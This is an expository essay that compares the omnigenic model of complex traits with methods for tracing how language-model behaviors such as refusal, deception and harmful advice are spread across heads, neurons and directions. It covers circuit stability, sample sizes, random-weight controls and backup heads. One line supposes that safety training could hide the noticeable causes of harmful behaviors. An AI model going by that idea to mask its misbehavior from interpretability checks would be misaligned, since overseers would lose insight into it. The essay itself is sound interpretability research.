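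The genes expected to affect each trait stood out. Six of the ten strongest signals for urate lay near genes that transport urate in the kidney, and eight of the ten known genes in that transport system had a significant signal nearby. In the pathway that makes the liver release IGF-1, 10 of 14 genes had a significant signal nearby, and the odds of having one were 23 times those for other genes. About half of the 61 genes that build and break down steroid hormones had a signal for testosterone in women, men or both. The variants differed almost entirely between the sexes, and the genetic correlation between female and male testosterone was about zero.

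These pathways nevertheless accounted for little of the heritability due to common variants. For urate, the gene SLC2A9 alone accounted for 20% of that heritability. Excluding that gene, the core pathways contributed between about 1% and 11%. Even these figures may be too high, because Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues counted the heritability of whole blocks of DNA around the core genes, and the blocks averaged well over a million letters. They estimated that about 4,000 common variants affect testosterone in each sex and about 12,000 affect urate. The same method gave an estimate of 80,000 for height.

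Liu and colleagues had calculated that variants near core genes would account for about 30% of heritability if the core genes varied independently. The lower figures could mean that the core genes vary together, or that the list of core genes is incomplete.

Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues showed that core genes exist for these traits and contribute little of the variance, but they lacked the data to test the model's other claim, that the rest of the heritability reaches the traits through those genes. They cite one encouraging result from other researchers, who found that polygenic scores for several traits correlate with the expression of the traits' core genes.

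In *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun (2025) examined what happens to core genes when other genes are disturbed. They concentrated on ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. They started with 379 genes in which single mutations cause disorders with similar symptoms, and trained a machine-learning system to find other genes with similar expression, association signals and network connections. They then used existing experiments in which researchers had raised or lowered the activity of one gene at a time in human cells. About a third of these changes affected the predicted core genes differently from the peripheral genes. The pattern held across several traits and cell types, but did not appear when they replaced the core genes with random genes or with genes from association studies.

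This is evidence that many genes can influence a core set in a coordinated way, but it does not show how much heritability this influence accounts for. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the machine-learning system chose core genes partly by their position in regulatory networks, and genes with similar positions might respond alike whether or not they act directly on the disease.

The two studies also differ on whether effects add up. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues found no sign of interaction among the 77 strongest variants for IGF-1 and only weak signs among the 38 strongest for urate. When Ratajczak and colleagues simulated changes to two core genes at once, one change often weakened or strengthened the effect of the other. The simulations are less direct evidence than the measurements in people. Both results could still be right, because common variants change genes only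 slightly, and small changes are more likely to add up than large ones.

### Whether common diseases have a small core

Naomi Wray and colleagues objected in 2018 that common diseases are more complex than the omnigenic model implies. Wray restates the objection using the 2021 results in a later book chapter, *Hypotheses of How Common Variants Create Risk for Psychiatric Disorders*. Urate level is among the simplest human traits, yet the known core explains only a small part of its heritability. A common disease probably combines hundreds of such traits. Type 2 diabetes can involve poor insulin secretion, insulin resistance and disturbed fat metabolism, and most patients have a mixture of these problems that does not fit any one subtype. Each patient also has an almost unique set of risk variants.

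Wray also has a practical worry, because researchers have used the model as a reason to look for core genes and study them one by one, with methods designed for diseases that a single mutation causes. Several groups have listed candidate core genes. Ratnakumar, Weinhold and colleagues (2020), in *Protein-Protein interactions uncover candidate 'core genes' within omnigenic disease networks*, applied their method to 1,381 association studies and named 1,865 candidates, but only 343 of the studies yielded any. Wray would prefer experiments on many variants together, for example on cells from people with very high and very low polygenic scores.

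The model's proponents had already answered an early version of this argument in *The Omnigenic Model* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017), a reply to several commentators. They agreed that a diagnosis such as schizophrenia may lump together different conditions. But they doubted that merging a few conditions could explain why so much of the genome is involved, unless each condition already involved much of the genome by itself. The urate result supports them. Most of the heritability of urate appears to act through one organ, the kidney, yet thousands of variants contribute.

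Boyle and colleagues conceded in their original paper that some diseases may have no core genes at all, because the activity of all genes together might determine a cell's state and so the risk of disease. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that schizophrenia probably has a very large number of core genes, none with a large effect. These concessions make the model easier to defend but less useful. If a disease has thousands of core genes, its many small causes don't act through a few genes, and a researcher who knew all the core genes would still face thousands of small causes. The model is most informative for traits like urate, where researchers could list the core genes before they looked at the association data.

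### Selection and the flat distribution of effects

O'Connor and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that natural selection makes traits look more spread out than the underlying biology is. A variant that badly disrupts an important gene tends to harm its carriers, who have fewer children on average, so the variant stays rare or disappears. Variants that disrupt the same gene slightly, or a less important gene, can become common.

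The variance formula shows how strong this flattening can be. The common variant in the earlier calculation, with an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, explained 0.02% of the variance. A variant with 25 times the effect, 0.5 standard deviations, that selection has kept to one chromosome in 10,000 would explain 0.005%, a quarter as much. Ranking the two by variance explained would therefore put the gene with the much larger effect second.

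Liu and colleagues accept that this happens and cite it as a reason why important genes may add less heritability than their biological role would suggest. It could also help explain why core pathways contributed so little to the three blood measurements. But selection can only limit the effects that genes already have, so it doesn't explain why so many genes affect a trait, which is what the network is meant to explain. Selection and network effects could easily both be at work in the same trait.

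Effects of similar size are therefore poor evidence that their causes are equally important. Safety training might even out the effects behind a model's harmful behaviors in a similar way, by removing the causes big enough to notice.

### Small variants and strong drugs

Researchers can also underestimate a gene because common variants barely change how it works. The gene HMGCR carries the instructions for an enzyme that liver cells need to make cholesterol. Common variants near it change LDL cholesterol levels by only about 2% per copy. Statins, which block the enzyme, typically lower LDL by 30% or more. When liver cells run short of cholesterol, they make more LDL receptors and take more LDL out of the blood.

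An association study measures the product αγ in the formula for Δ. For HMGCR, α is small because the variants hardly alter the gene, while γ is large. A drug replaces α with its own change, which can be many times larger. In the example with three core genes, a drug that lowered the expression of one core gene by 3 units would shift the trait by 3, if the relation stayed linear over such a large change. That shift is fifteen times the one caused by the variant beside that gene.

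Useful drug targets don't have to be core genes either. PCSK9, another important drug target for cholesterol, acts by breaking down the LDL receptor. Liu and colleagues note that it is peripheral by their definition because it regulates another gene's product, though they were tempted to call it core.

An engineer who ranks attention heads by how much their ordinary variation affects a behavior can make the same mistake. A head whose output hardly varies between prompts will rank low, even if forcing its output to an unusual value would change the behavior completely.

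### Two hypotheses for language models

The formula for a variant has a close counterpart in a neural network. If an engineer changes one weight very slightly, the resulting change in a behavior is

(effect of the weight on activation 1) × (effect of activation 1 on the behavior) + (the same product for activation 2) + …

This is the chain rule of calculus. Geneticists can never be sure they have found all the core genes, but in a transformer it is easy to identify a complete intermediate stage. Everything the first ten layers contribute to the answer has to pass through the running vectors after layer ten, one for each token. If each vector holds 4,096 numbers, the sum has 4,096 terms for each token. Nobody knows in advance whether most of the effect comes from a few directions in this 4,096-dimensional space or from a great many.

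One hypothesis is that a behavior is spread out at every stage. Many weights contribute to it, their effects travel along many directions, and no layer has a few directions that carry most of the total effect. The alternative is that equally many weights contribute, but the behavior is narrow at a later stage because they act mostly by moving the activations along a few shared directions, as the peripheral genes in the example act through three core genes.

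An engineer could test this with an experiment based on Liu and colleagues' definition of core genes. She would take a model that picked up a bad behavior in fine-tuning and run it while holding its activations along a few chosen directions at the values they have in the original model. If the behavior acts through those directions, it should largely disappear, even though every altered weight is still in place. If the behavior is spread out at every stage, no small set of directions will have that effect.

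A narrow stage is informative only if it comes well before the output, because every behavior narrows at the end, when the model chooses the next token. A direction in the last layer that raises the score of the word "Sorry" might pass the test for refusal without explaining how the model decides to refuse. A direction that controlled refusals in different wordings and languages would be more convincing.

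The sum is also reliable only for small changes. Wray notes that genetic risks can add up on an underlying scale of liability, but the risk of disease rises very unevenly because people fall ill only once they pass a threshold. A model that either refuses or complies may have a similar threshold. Changing one weight could then have no visible effect on most prompts but reverse the model's response to a few that were already near the threshold.

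Under both hypotheses, many weights each have a tiny effect, so an engineer cannot tell which is right by testing weights one at a time.

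## Measuring how concentrated a behavior is

To measure concentration, an engineer expresses the behavior as a number, chooses a kind of component, measures how much each component affects the number, and summarizes the effects. Her choices at each step can make the same behavior look concentrated or spread out.

### From a behavior to a list of effects

Researchers have mostly worked on grammar, where the number m is easy to define. After "The keys on the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", so m can be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". For refusal, m might be the score of a typical first word of a refusal minus that of a typical first word of a helpful reply. Harmful advice is harder to measure because it takes a whole answer to express, so m may have to be the share of answers that a grader marks as harmful.

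Whether m uses scores or probabilities affects how important each component looks. Suppose six components each add 1 to the difference in scores, for a total of 6. The preferred word then gets 99.8% of the probability that the two words share. Removing one component lowers this to 99.3%, and removing all six lowers it to 50%. In scores, each component accounts for a sixth of the preference. In probabilities, removing one has less than 1% of the effect of removing all six, so every component looks negligible. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) also generally prefer scores in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, because scores may better reveal components that work against a behavior.

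The effect of component i is

aᵢ = m(normal run) − m(run with component i patched),

where the patched run uses the component's output from another prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet". A separate run for every component would take too long in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects from the gradient, which gives the rate at which m changes with each activation. Multiplying that rate by the difference between the two activations gives an estimate for every component at once, at the cost of two ordinary runs and one backward pass. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared such estimates with real patching for 1,000 features. The correlation was 0.84 overall and above 0.95 among the top 5%. The estimates are therefore probably least accurate for small effects, which is a drawback when the question is how much the small effects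 add up to.

Engineers usually average each component's effect over many prompts, which can make a concentrated behavior look spread out. Suppose a behavior depends on one attention head in each of 100 prompts, but a different head each time. Each of the 100 heads will then average 1% of the effect. It is safer to also summarize the effects for each prompt separately.

### Three summaries that can disagree

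The simplest summary is the share of the total effect that the k strongest components hold. With the n components in order of strength, and ignoring signs, it is

S(k) = (|a₁| + … + |aₖ|) / (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

This adds up effects that the engineer measured separately. A more demanding test keeps k components intact together and replaces all the others with their averages over many texts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure how much of the behavior survives by

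F = (m(only the k components) − m(no components)) / (m(whole model) − m(no components)).

The second summary is the smallest k for which F reaches 0.9. The 0.9 threshold is a convention, and papers differ. Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits that restored 80%, while Marks and colleagues reported how many components it took to explain half. Counts from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. One benchmark used in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* avoids choosing a threshold by averaging the gap between F and 1 over all circuit sizes.

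The third summary is the effective number of components,

N = (a₁² + a₂² + …)² / (a₁⁴ + a₂⁴ + …).

N is n if n components have equal effects, and 1 if a single component has all the effect. Geneticists use almost the same formula. O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection*, multiply it by 3 so that it equals the number of variants when the effects follow a normal distribution. In their example, 100 variants affect a trait. Four account for a sixth of the heritability each, and the other 96 share the remaining third. The effective number is about 9. They prefer this measure to counting every variant with an effect, partly because such counts depend on how weak an effect the study can detect.

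The three summaries can disagree badly. Suppose one component has an effect of 0.5 and 500 others have an effect of 0.001 each, and the effects simply add up to 1:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Share held by the strongest component | 50% |
| Smallest number that restores 90% | 401 |
| Effective number N | 1.004 |
| Same formula with plain effects in place of squares | 4 |
| Effective number based on entropy | 45 |
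| Components with any effect | 501 |

An engineer who relied on N would remove one component and expect the behavior to disappear, but half of it would remain. The fourth row is the participation ratio, (Σ|a|)² / Σa², applied to the effects themselves. The fifth row is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each component's share of the total. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that entropy-based measures respond more to a long tail of small values.

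N barely reflects the tail of small effects because it is calculated from squared effects. Squaring suits genetics, where the aim is to explain differences between people. People inherit different mixtures of variants, so the small effects mostly cancel. Five hundred independent variants with standardized effects of 0.001 have a combined standard deviation of √500 × 0.001, or about 0.022, compared with 0.5 for the strong variant, so they explain almost none of the differences. In a single model, however, all 500 components are present in every run. If their effects have the same sign, they add up to 0.5, as much as the strong component.

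All these figures describe what it takes to produce a behavior, which can differ from what it takes to break it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it reproduces the behavior, and complete if removing it does as much damage as removing every component under study. In experiments by Marks and colleagues, about 100 features were needed to reproduce most of a small model's ability to match verbs to subjects, but removing only a few destroyed it. Similarly, a process that needs every one of its steps fails when one is missing. Disabling a behavior may therefore require finding far fewer components than accounting for it.

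### The same behavior in different units

Suppose a behavior follows a single direction in a running vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and the direction is spread evenly over all of them. Each of its coordinates is then 1/64 or −1/64. A later layer reads how far the activation lies along the direction by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Deleting one coordinate removes (1/64)², or 1/4,096, of the direction's squared length and lowers the reading by the same fraction. An engineer would have to delete 3,687 coordinates to remove 90% of the signal, but deleting the direction removes all of it. The effective number is therefore 4,096 when counting coordinates and 1 when counting directions.

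The coordinates of the running vector are arbitrary. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would leave the model's answers the same, but could completely change the counts. Neurons are less arbitrary because the nonlinear rule acts on each one separately.

Experiments on subject–verb agreement show how much this matters:

| Kind of component | Model | Behavior reproduced | Number needed |
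|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Pythia-70M | Over half | About 100 |
| Coordinates | Pythia-70M | Half | About 1,500 |
| Features | Gemma-2-2B | Over half | About 500 |
| Coordinates | Gemma-2-2B | Half | About 50,000 |
| Neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | Nearly all | About 200 |

The first four rows come from Marks and colleagues, who called the coordinates "neurons" although many of them come after a matrix has mixed the real neurons together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* counted neurons before that mixing and found circuits about 100 times smaller than those made of mixed outputs. The gap was about as large in Gemma-2-2B. A better way of estimating effects then reduced the number for Llama to about 200. Much of the apparent spread over tens of thousands of neurons therefore came from measuring after the mixing. The feature counts are also somewhat too low, because the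 circuits could include the autoencoder's errors, and each error counts as one component even though it is a whole vector. All the counts treat the same component at two positions in a sentence as two components.

In the same study, 257 neurons passed the threshold in a trace of how Llama-3.1-8B's chat version works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. But on most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, so a behavior with many contributors can still have one component that controls it.

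The number of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. Sarkar and Deka studied one layer of Gemma-2-2B on ordinary text with autoencoders of different sizes. In the smallest dictionary, 328 of the 16,384 features passed their threshold. In a dictionary of about a million features, 1,427 passed the same threshold, because a larger dictionary divides the same activations more finely. The participation ratio of the effects stayed near 280 at every size, so it is a better basis for comparison than a count of features above a threshold.

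The architecture defines heads and weights, so two engineers will agree on what they are counting. But a count of heads cannot show whether a behavior uses all two million or so of a head's weights or only a few thousand. Single weights are a finer unit, but the effect of removing one can be too small to measure. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set individual weights to zero in four small models and measured how much worse the models predicted text. The effects ranged from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001, which is too small to distinguish from noise. In the two ordinary models, hardly any weight had an effect above 0.0001. A weight's size is also an unreliable substitute for measuring its effect. A paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, explains that large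 effective weights can connect features that never interact on real text.

When counting directions, it is easy to get a count of one that doesn't show the behavior is concentrated. If m depends linearly on the running vector h, so that m = w·h, the single direction w accounts for all of m, whatever the behavior is. On a single prompt, m is close to linear for small changes to h. An engineer can therefore nearly always find one direction that changes a behavior on one prompt, and has to test whether that direction also works on other prompts.

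She could measure this by computing the gradient g of m on each prompt, which is the direction in which m rises fastest, and averaging the matrices ggᵀ over all prompts. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the average show how the squared gradients are divided among perpendicular directions, and

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

is the effective number of directions. It is 1 if the gradient points the same way on every prompt, and 100 if the gradients on 100 prompts are equally long and all perpendicular. Rotating the space does not change it, so the problem of arbitrary coordinates disappears.

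Sarkar and Deka define a similar measure for a model's whole output and estimate it indirectly. Their estimate for one layer of Gemma-2-2B is about 1,990 of the 2,304 possible directions, with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130. The upper end is more than twice the number of possible directions, so the estimate gives an order of magnitude at best. They expect a single task to use far fewer directions.

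### Larger models and models with few connections

Circuits tend to contain more components in larger models. Tigges and colleagues studied four simple tasks in EleutherAI's Pythia models, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They measured circuit size by counting attention heads and neuron layers. The correlation between model size and circuit size was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. However, it is based on only a handful of model sizes, and circuit sizes also fluctuated during training.

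Larger models also have more components. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) removed attention layers and neuron layers one at a time and measured how well a model still identified who performs the action in a sentence. In a model with 400,000 weights, an average of 2.3 of the 4 layers accounted for 80% of the total effect. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights, the average was 21.3 of 48. The ability was spread over about nine times as many layers in the larger model, but it was slightly more concentrated as a share of all layers, which fell from 58% to 44%. The count matters more to an engineer who has to examine every component involved.

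These models are all far smaller than the largest current ones, and matching verbs to subjects is much simpler than deception, so the trend might not continue. Sarkar and Deka report that the number of causally active features did not grow between Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion weights, but they selected the top 2% of 16,384 features in each model, which guarantees 328 both times. They also applied the larger model's threshold to the smaller model and got 336 features, which is better evidence.

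Training can change how concentrated a behavior is much more than model size does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron in such a model has a few dozen connections instead of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it at a fixed level. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

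One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model still performed its tasks when Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuits with averages, and did much worse when they removed only the circuits.

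Two models that predict text equally well can therefore differ greatly in how concentrated their behaviors are, so concentration depends partly on how engineers train a model and is not a fixed property of the behavior itself. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate an existing model on a narrow set of prompts about deception or refusal. They tested this approach only on quotation marks and the punctuation at the end of a line of code.

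The small circuits may also misrepresent how the original model works. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weak on one of its three tasks. It then applied the same search to a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, while the circuit for choosing "she" or "he" had about 10. There is no reason for the original model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled one from parts that normally do something else.

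The replication also showed how a spread-out behavior can look concentrated. A transformer rescales its running vector to a standard size just before computing its word scores. Suppose 100 nodes each push slightly toward the right word. If the search keeps five of them and removes most of the rest of the vector, the rescaling magnifies those five and the model still answers correctly. In the replication, fixing the rescaling at its original values made the circuits much larger, and replacing the removed nodes with their averages instead of zeros usually made them larger too. The smallest k that restores 90% is open to the same error because it also depends on what the model does after the engineer removes almost everything.

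### One model and a population

Patching describes causes within one model, but heritability describes differences among people, so how evenly it is spread depends on which variants happen to be common as well as on how genes work. O'Connor and colleagues found that heritability was spread about four times more evenly among common variants than among less common ones across 33 traits. They attribute this to natural selection, which keeps the variants with the largest effects rare.

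*Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* models an extreme case in which every causal variant explains the same share of a trait's variance, whatever its frequency. The trait would then look perfectly evenly spread across the variants, even though rare variants had much larger effects on their carriers than common ones. According to the paper, real traits usually follow a weaker version of this pattern. A patching experiment involves no such frequencies, so an effective number of 5,000 would mean different things for a trait and a behavior.

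The closest thing to a population of models is a set of fine-tuned copies or the checkpoints saved during training. Tigges and colleagues examined 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model. In the model with 160 million weights, the main attention head for continuing sequences, such as "12" after "11", lost this function toward the end of training as another head took it over. An association study across late checkpoints could easily find no link between the first head and the model's performance, even if the model depended on that head for most of its training. Checkpoints also descend from one another, so they resemble generations of a single family more than a population.

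Separately fine-tuned copies would be a better population, but they have no equivalent of genetic reshuffling. Inheritance reshuffles DNA in every generation, and genetic studies depend on this to distinguish the effects of variants that lie far apart. Fine-tuning changes all the weights together in response to the same examples, and no later step separates those changes.

Engineers can do the shuffling themselves, because they can alter any weight in a model. They could divide the weights that fine-tuning changed into 1,000 blocks, then build hybrids that take a random half of the blocks from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the original. A regression of the behavior's strength on which blocks came from the fine-tuned model would then estimate each block's effect. A genetic study needs hundreds of thousands of people to find a variant that explains 0.02% of the variance in a trait,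 largely because everything else that differs between people acts as noise. The hybrids differ only in their blocks and can all be run on the same prompts. If the blocks' effects add together, little more than 1,000 hybrids would be enough to work out all of them.

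## What rankings of components miss

Ranking attention heads by their measured effect on a behavior can miss part of what causes it, though engineers usually treat the strongest heads as the cause. A different set of prompts might produce a different ranking, and two heads that can do the same job may both end up at the bottom. The heads' separate effects may not add up to their joint effect, and part of the behavior may lie outside the components that engineers can name.

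### Effects that vary from prompt to prompt

A circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much it changes with the sample. They studied three small models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the chat version of that Llama model. The three tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, naming a year later than the one in the prompt, and completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. For each task they bootstrapped 100 new datasets, drawing at random from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They then searched for a circuit using each dataset.

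The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. With bootstrapping, the average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Overlap ranged from 0.33 for the chat model on years to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verbs. Fresh prompts of the same type and paraphrased prompts both gave averages of about 0.8, so bootstrapping may make circuits look less stable than they are.

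A stable circuit can still be wrong. Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for verbs had an average overlap of 0.66, but their answers differed from the full model's on 80% of prompts.

Much of the instability arises because a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, without gradient estimates, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With the usual gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. A circuit search keeps the connections whose average effect is above some cutoff, so small changes in the averages determine which connections near the cutoff it keeps. The choice of method can matter even more. In the chat model, some ways of estimating and averaging the effects produced circuits with an overlap of less than 0.1 with the most typical circuit for the task.

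The circuits did, however, draw on a small subset of the model's connections. In 330 searches for the circuit GPT-2 small uses to handle years, with varying data and settings, only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections ever appeared, and 94 of those appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. This resembles a genetic association study that identifies a region of the genome but not the causal variant. The resemblance is imperfect because the searches used closely related methods, which could all make the same mistakes.

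Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the overlap from at least 100 bootstrap samples and, tentatively, calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. They list bootstrap results for eight combinations of model and task, and only GPT-2 small on verbs passes.

### How many answers a small effect requires

Harmful advice is harder to measure than grammar because an engineer often has to count bad answers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of its answers, and removing one head lowers this to 39%. To detect the difference, she needs

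n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers with the head and as many without it. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, z₁ depends on the significance threshold, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of success. If the model has 368 heads and she tests them all, she should divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 368, for the same reason that geneticists divide it by a million. That makes z₁ about 3.82, so

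n = 4.66² × 0.4779 / 0.0001,

or roughly 104,000 answers per condition. Testing every head would take about 38 million. She could cut this almost in half by comparing all the heads with one very large sample from the intact model.

Detecting a head whose removal lowers the rate of misbehavior from 40% to 30% takes only about 1,000 answers per condition. A screen of that size would probably find one head responsible for a quarter of the misbehavior. If forty heads were each responsible for a fortieth, the screen would almost certainly find none of them. The engineer might conclude that no head matters or, with a more lenient threshold, report a few false positives, as the candidate-gene studies of depression did.

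*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives a more general formula for the required sample size that accounts for outliers. If outliers double the effective spread of the measurements, the sample must be four times as large.

The engineer needs far fewer prompts if she can use word scores instead of counting answers, because she can compare the same prompt with and without the head. If the effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean, as in GPT-2 small, the formula becomes (4.66 × 0.5)² and a handful of prompts is enough. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, she needs about 200. But this only helps if the score of one word is a good measure of the behavior, and it may not be, because a model might begin a harmful answer and a harmless one with the same word.

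### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for the number of places tested, found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, collects similar results from AI. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

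Correcting for the number of tests removes only some of these errors. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google, and then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random copies. In a similar test with parts of speech, only the probes on the trained model's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

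Layers with random weights preserve much of the information about which words a text contains, and a probe can use this to classify reviews even though the network has learned nothing about them. An engineer with a probe for deception should therefore compare it with probes trained the same way on copies of the model with random weights, because the probe may only have learned which words are common in deceptive texts.

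Networks with random weights are less useful as a check on ablation, because they don't refuse requests or give advice and so have no behavior to remove. The closest equivalent is the nonsense task in the previous section, for which a search found a small circuit that there was no reason to expect in the original model.

### Components that can replace each other

When either of two heads is enough to make a model refuse, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a short proof that circuits cannot establish which head is responsible in such a case, since a circuit with either head or both reproduces the behavior perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help because the two heads are interchangeable. Forcing one head to activate on a harmless request does reveal its role, because the model then refuses.

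*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes this arrangement as an OR gate and distinguishes it from two others. In an AND gate the behavior needs both components, and in an adder each contributes separately. If the whole behavior counts as 1, and the two parts of the adder are equally strong, the effects of removal are:

| Arrangement | Remove one | Remove the other | Remove both | Sum of single effects |
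|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If a behavior needs both of two components (AND), removing either one stops it. If either component is enough on its own (OR), the behavior continues after one is removed. A ranking based on single removals therefore puts AND components at the top and OR components at the bottom, although each pair is responsible for the whole behavior.

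The best-known real case is the task with Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, three heads called name movers copy the right name to the end of the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model prefers the right name by 2.57 in units of word score, and that removing all three heads changes this by only 0.28 because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the backups together with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

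In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a larger model, a member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion weights. They removed one layer at a time as the model completed 1,209 factual statements, and compared how much the predicted word's score fell with how much the layer's own output had added to it. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the layer had added. They had expected it to fall by at least as much, since later layers would lose an input too. When they removed attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late neuron layers, which normally lower the leading word's score, lowered it less.

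Some researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate for missing components because of dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random. But DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical result that offers another explanation. When training data have a hierarchical structure, ordinary training tends to spread predictive power over several components, so the others can compensate when one is missing.

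In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads in several families of models while the models read ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. They found such repair for many heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, though it sometimes exceeded the original loss, and it varied greatly from word to word. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final rescaling of the running vector. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

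### Counterweights and true backups

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe components that oppose another component's signal, which they call counterweights. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 0.4 for each unit the first one adds. Removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.6. The later neuron has only stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there, but an observer might think it had repaired 0.4 of the damage.

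Researchers tested whether later components act as spare parts or counterweights in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers weakened the signal in these neurons step by step and measured how 81 later components responded. A spare part should start to contribute only once the signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight's contribution should change steadily. Sixty-eight components changed in proportion to the signal, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

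An engineer could look for counterweights before removing anything, because the components that respond most strongly tend to have weights that read the direction the main neuron writes to. The correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs favored or opposed words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among other components could be quite different.

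*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that, in GPT-2's task with names, two counterweight heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers were removed. These heads normally lower the scores of names the model is about to repeat.

Counterweights may not account for all compensation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten information-retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. The heads that suppress copying weakened until they suppressed almost nothing, and the backup heads contributed more. When the researchers instead left the retrieval heads in place and blocked only their direct input to the backup heads, the backup heads' contribution barely changed or fell slightly. The backup heads must therefore respond to something that reaches them less directly.

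Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to tell a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant component. Their remedy is to remove the suspected main components first and then calculate, for every other head,

growth = (effect of removing the head when the main components are gone) − (effect of removing it when they are present).

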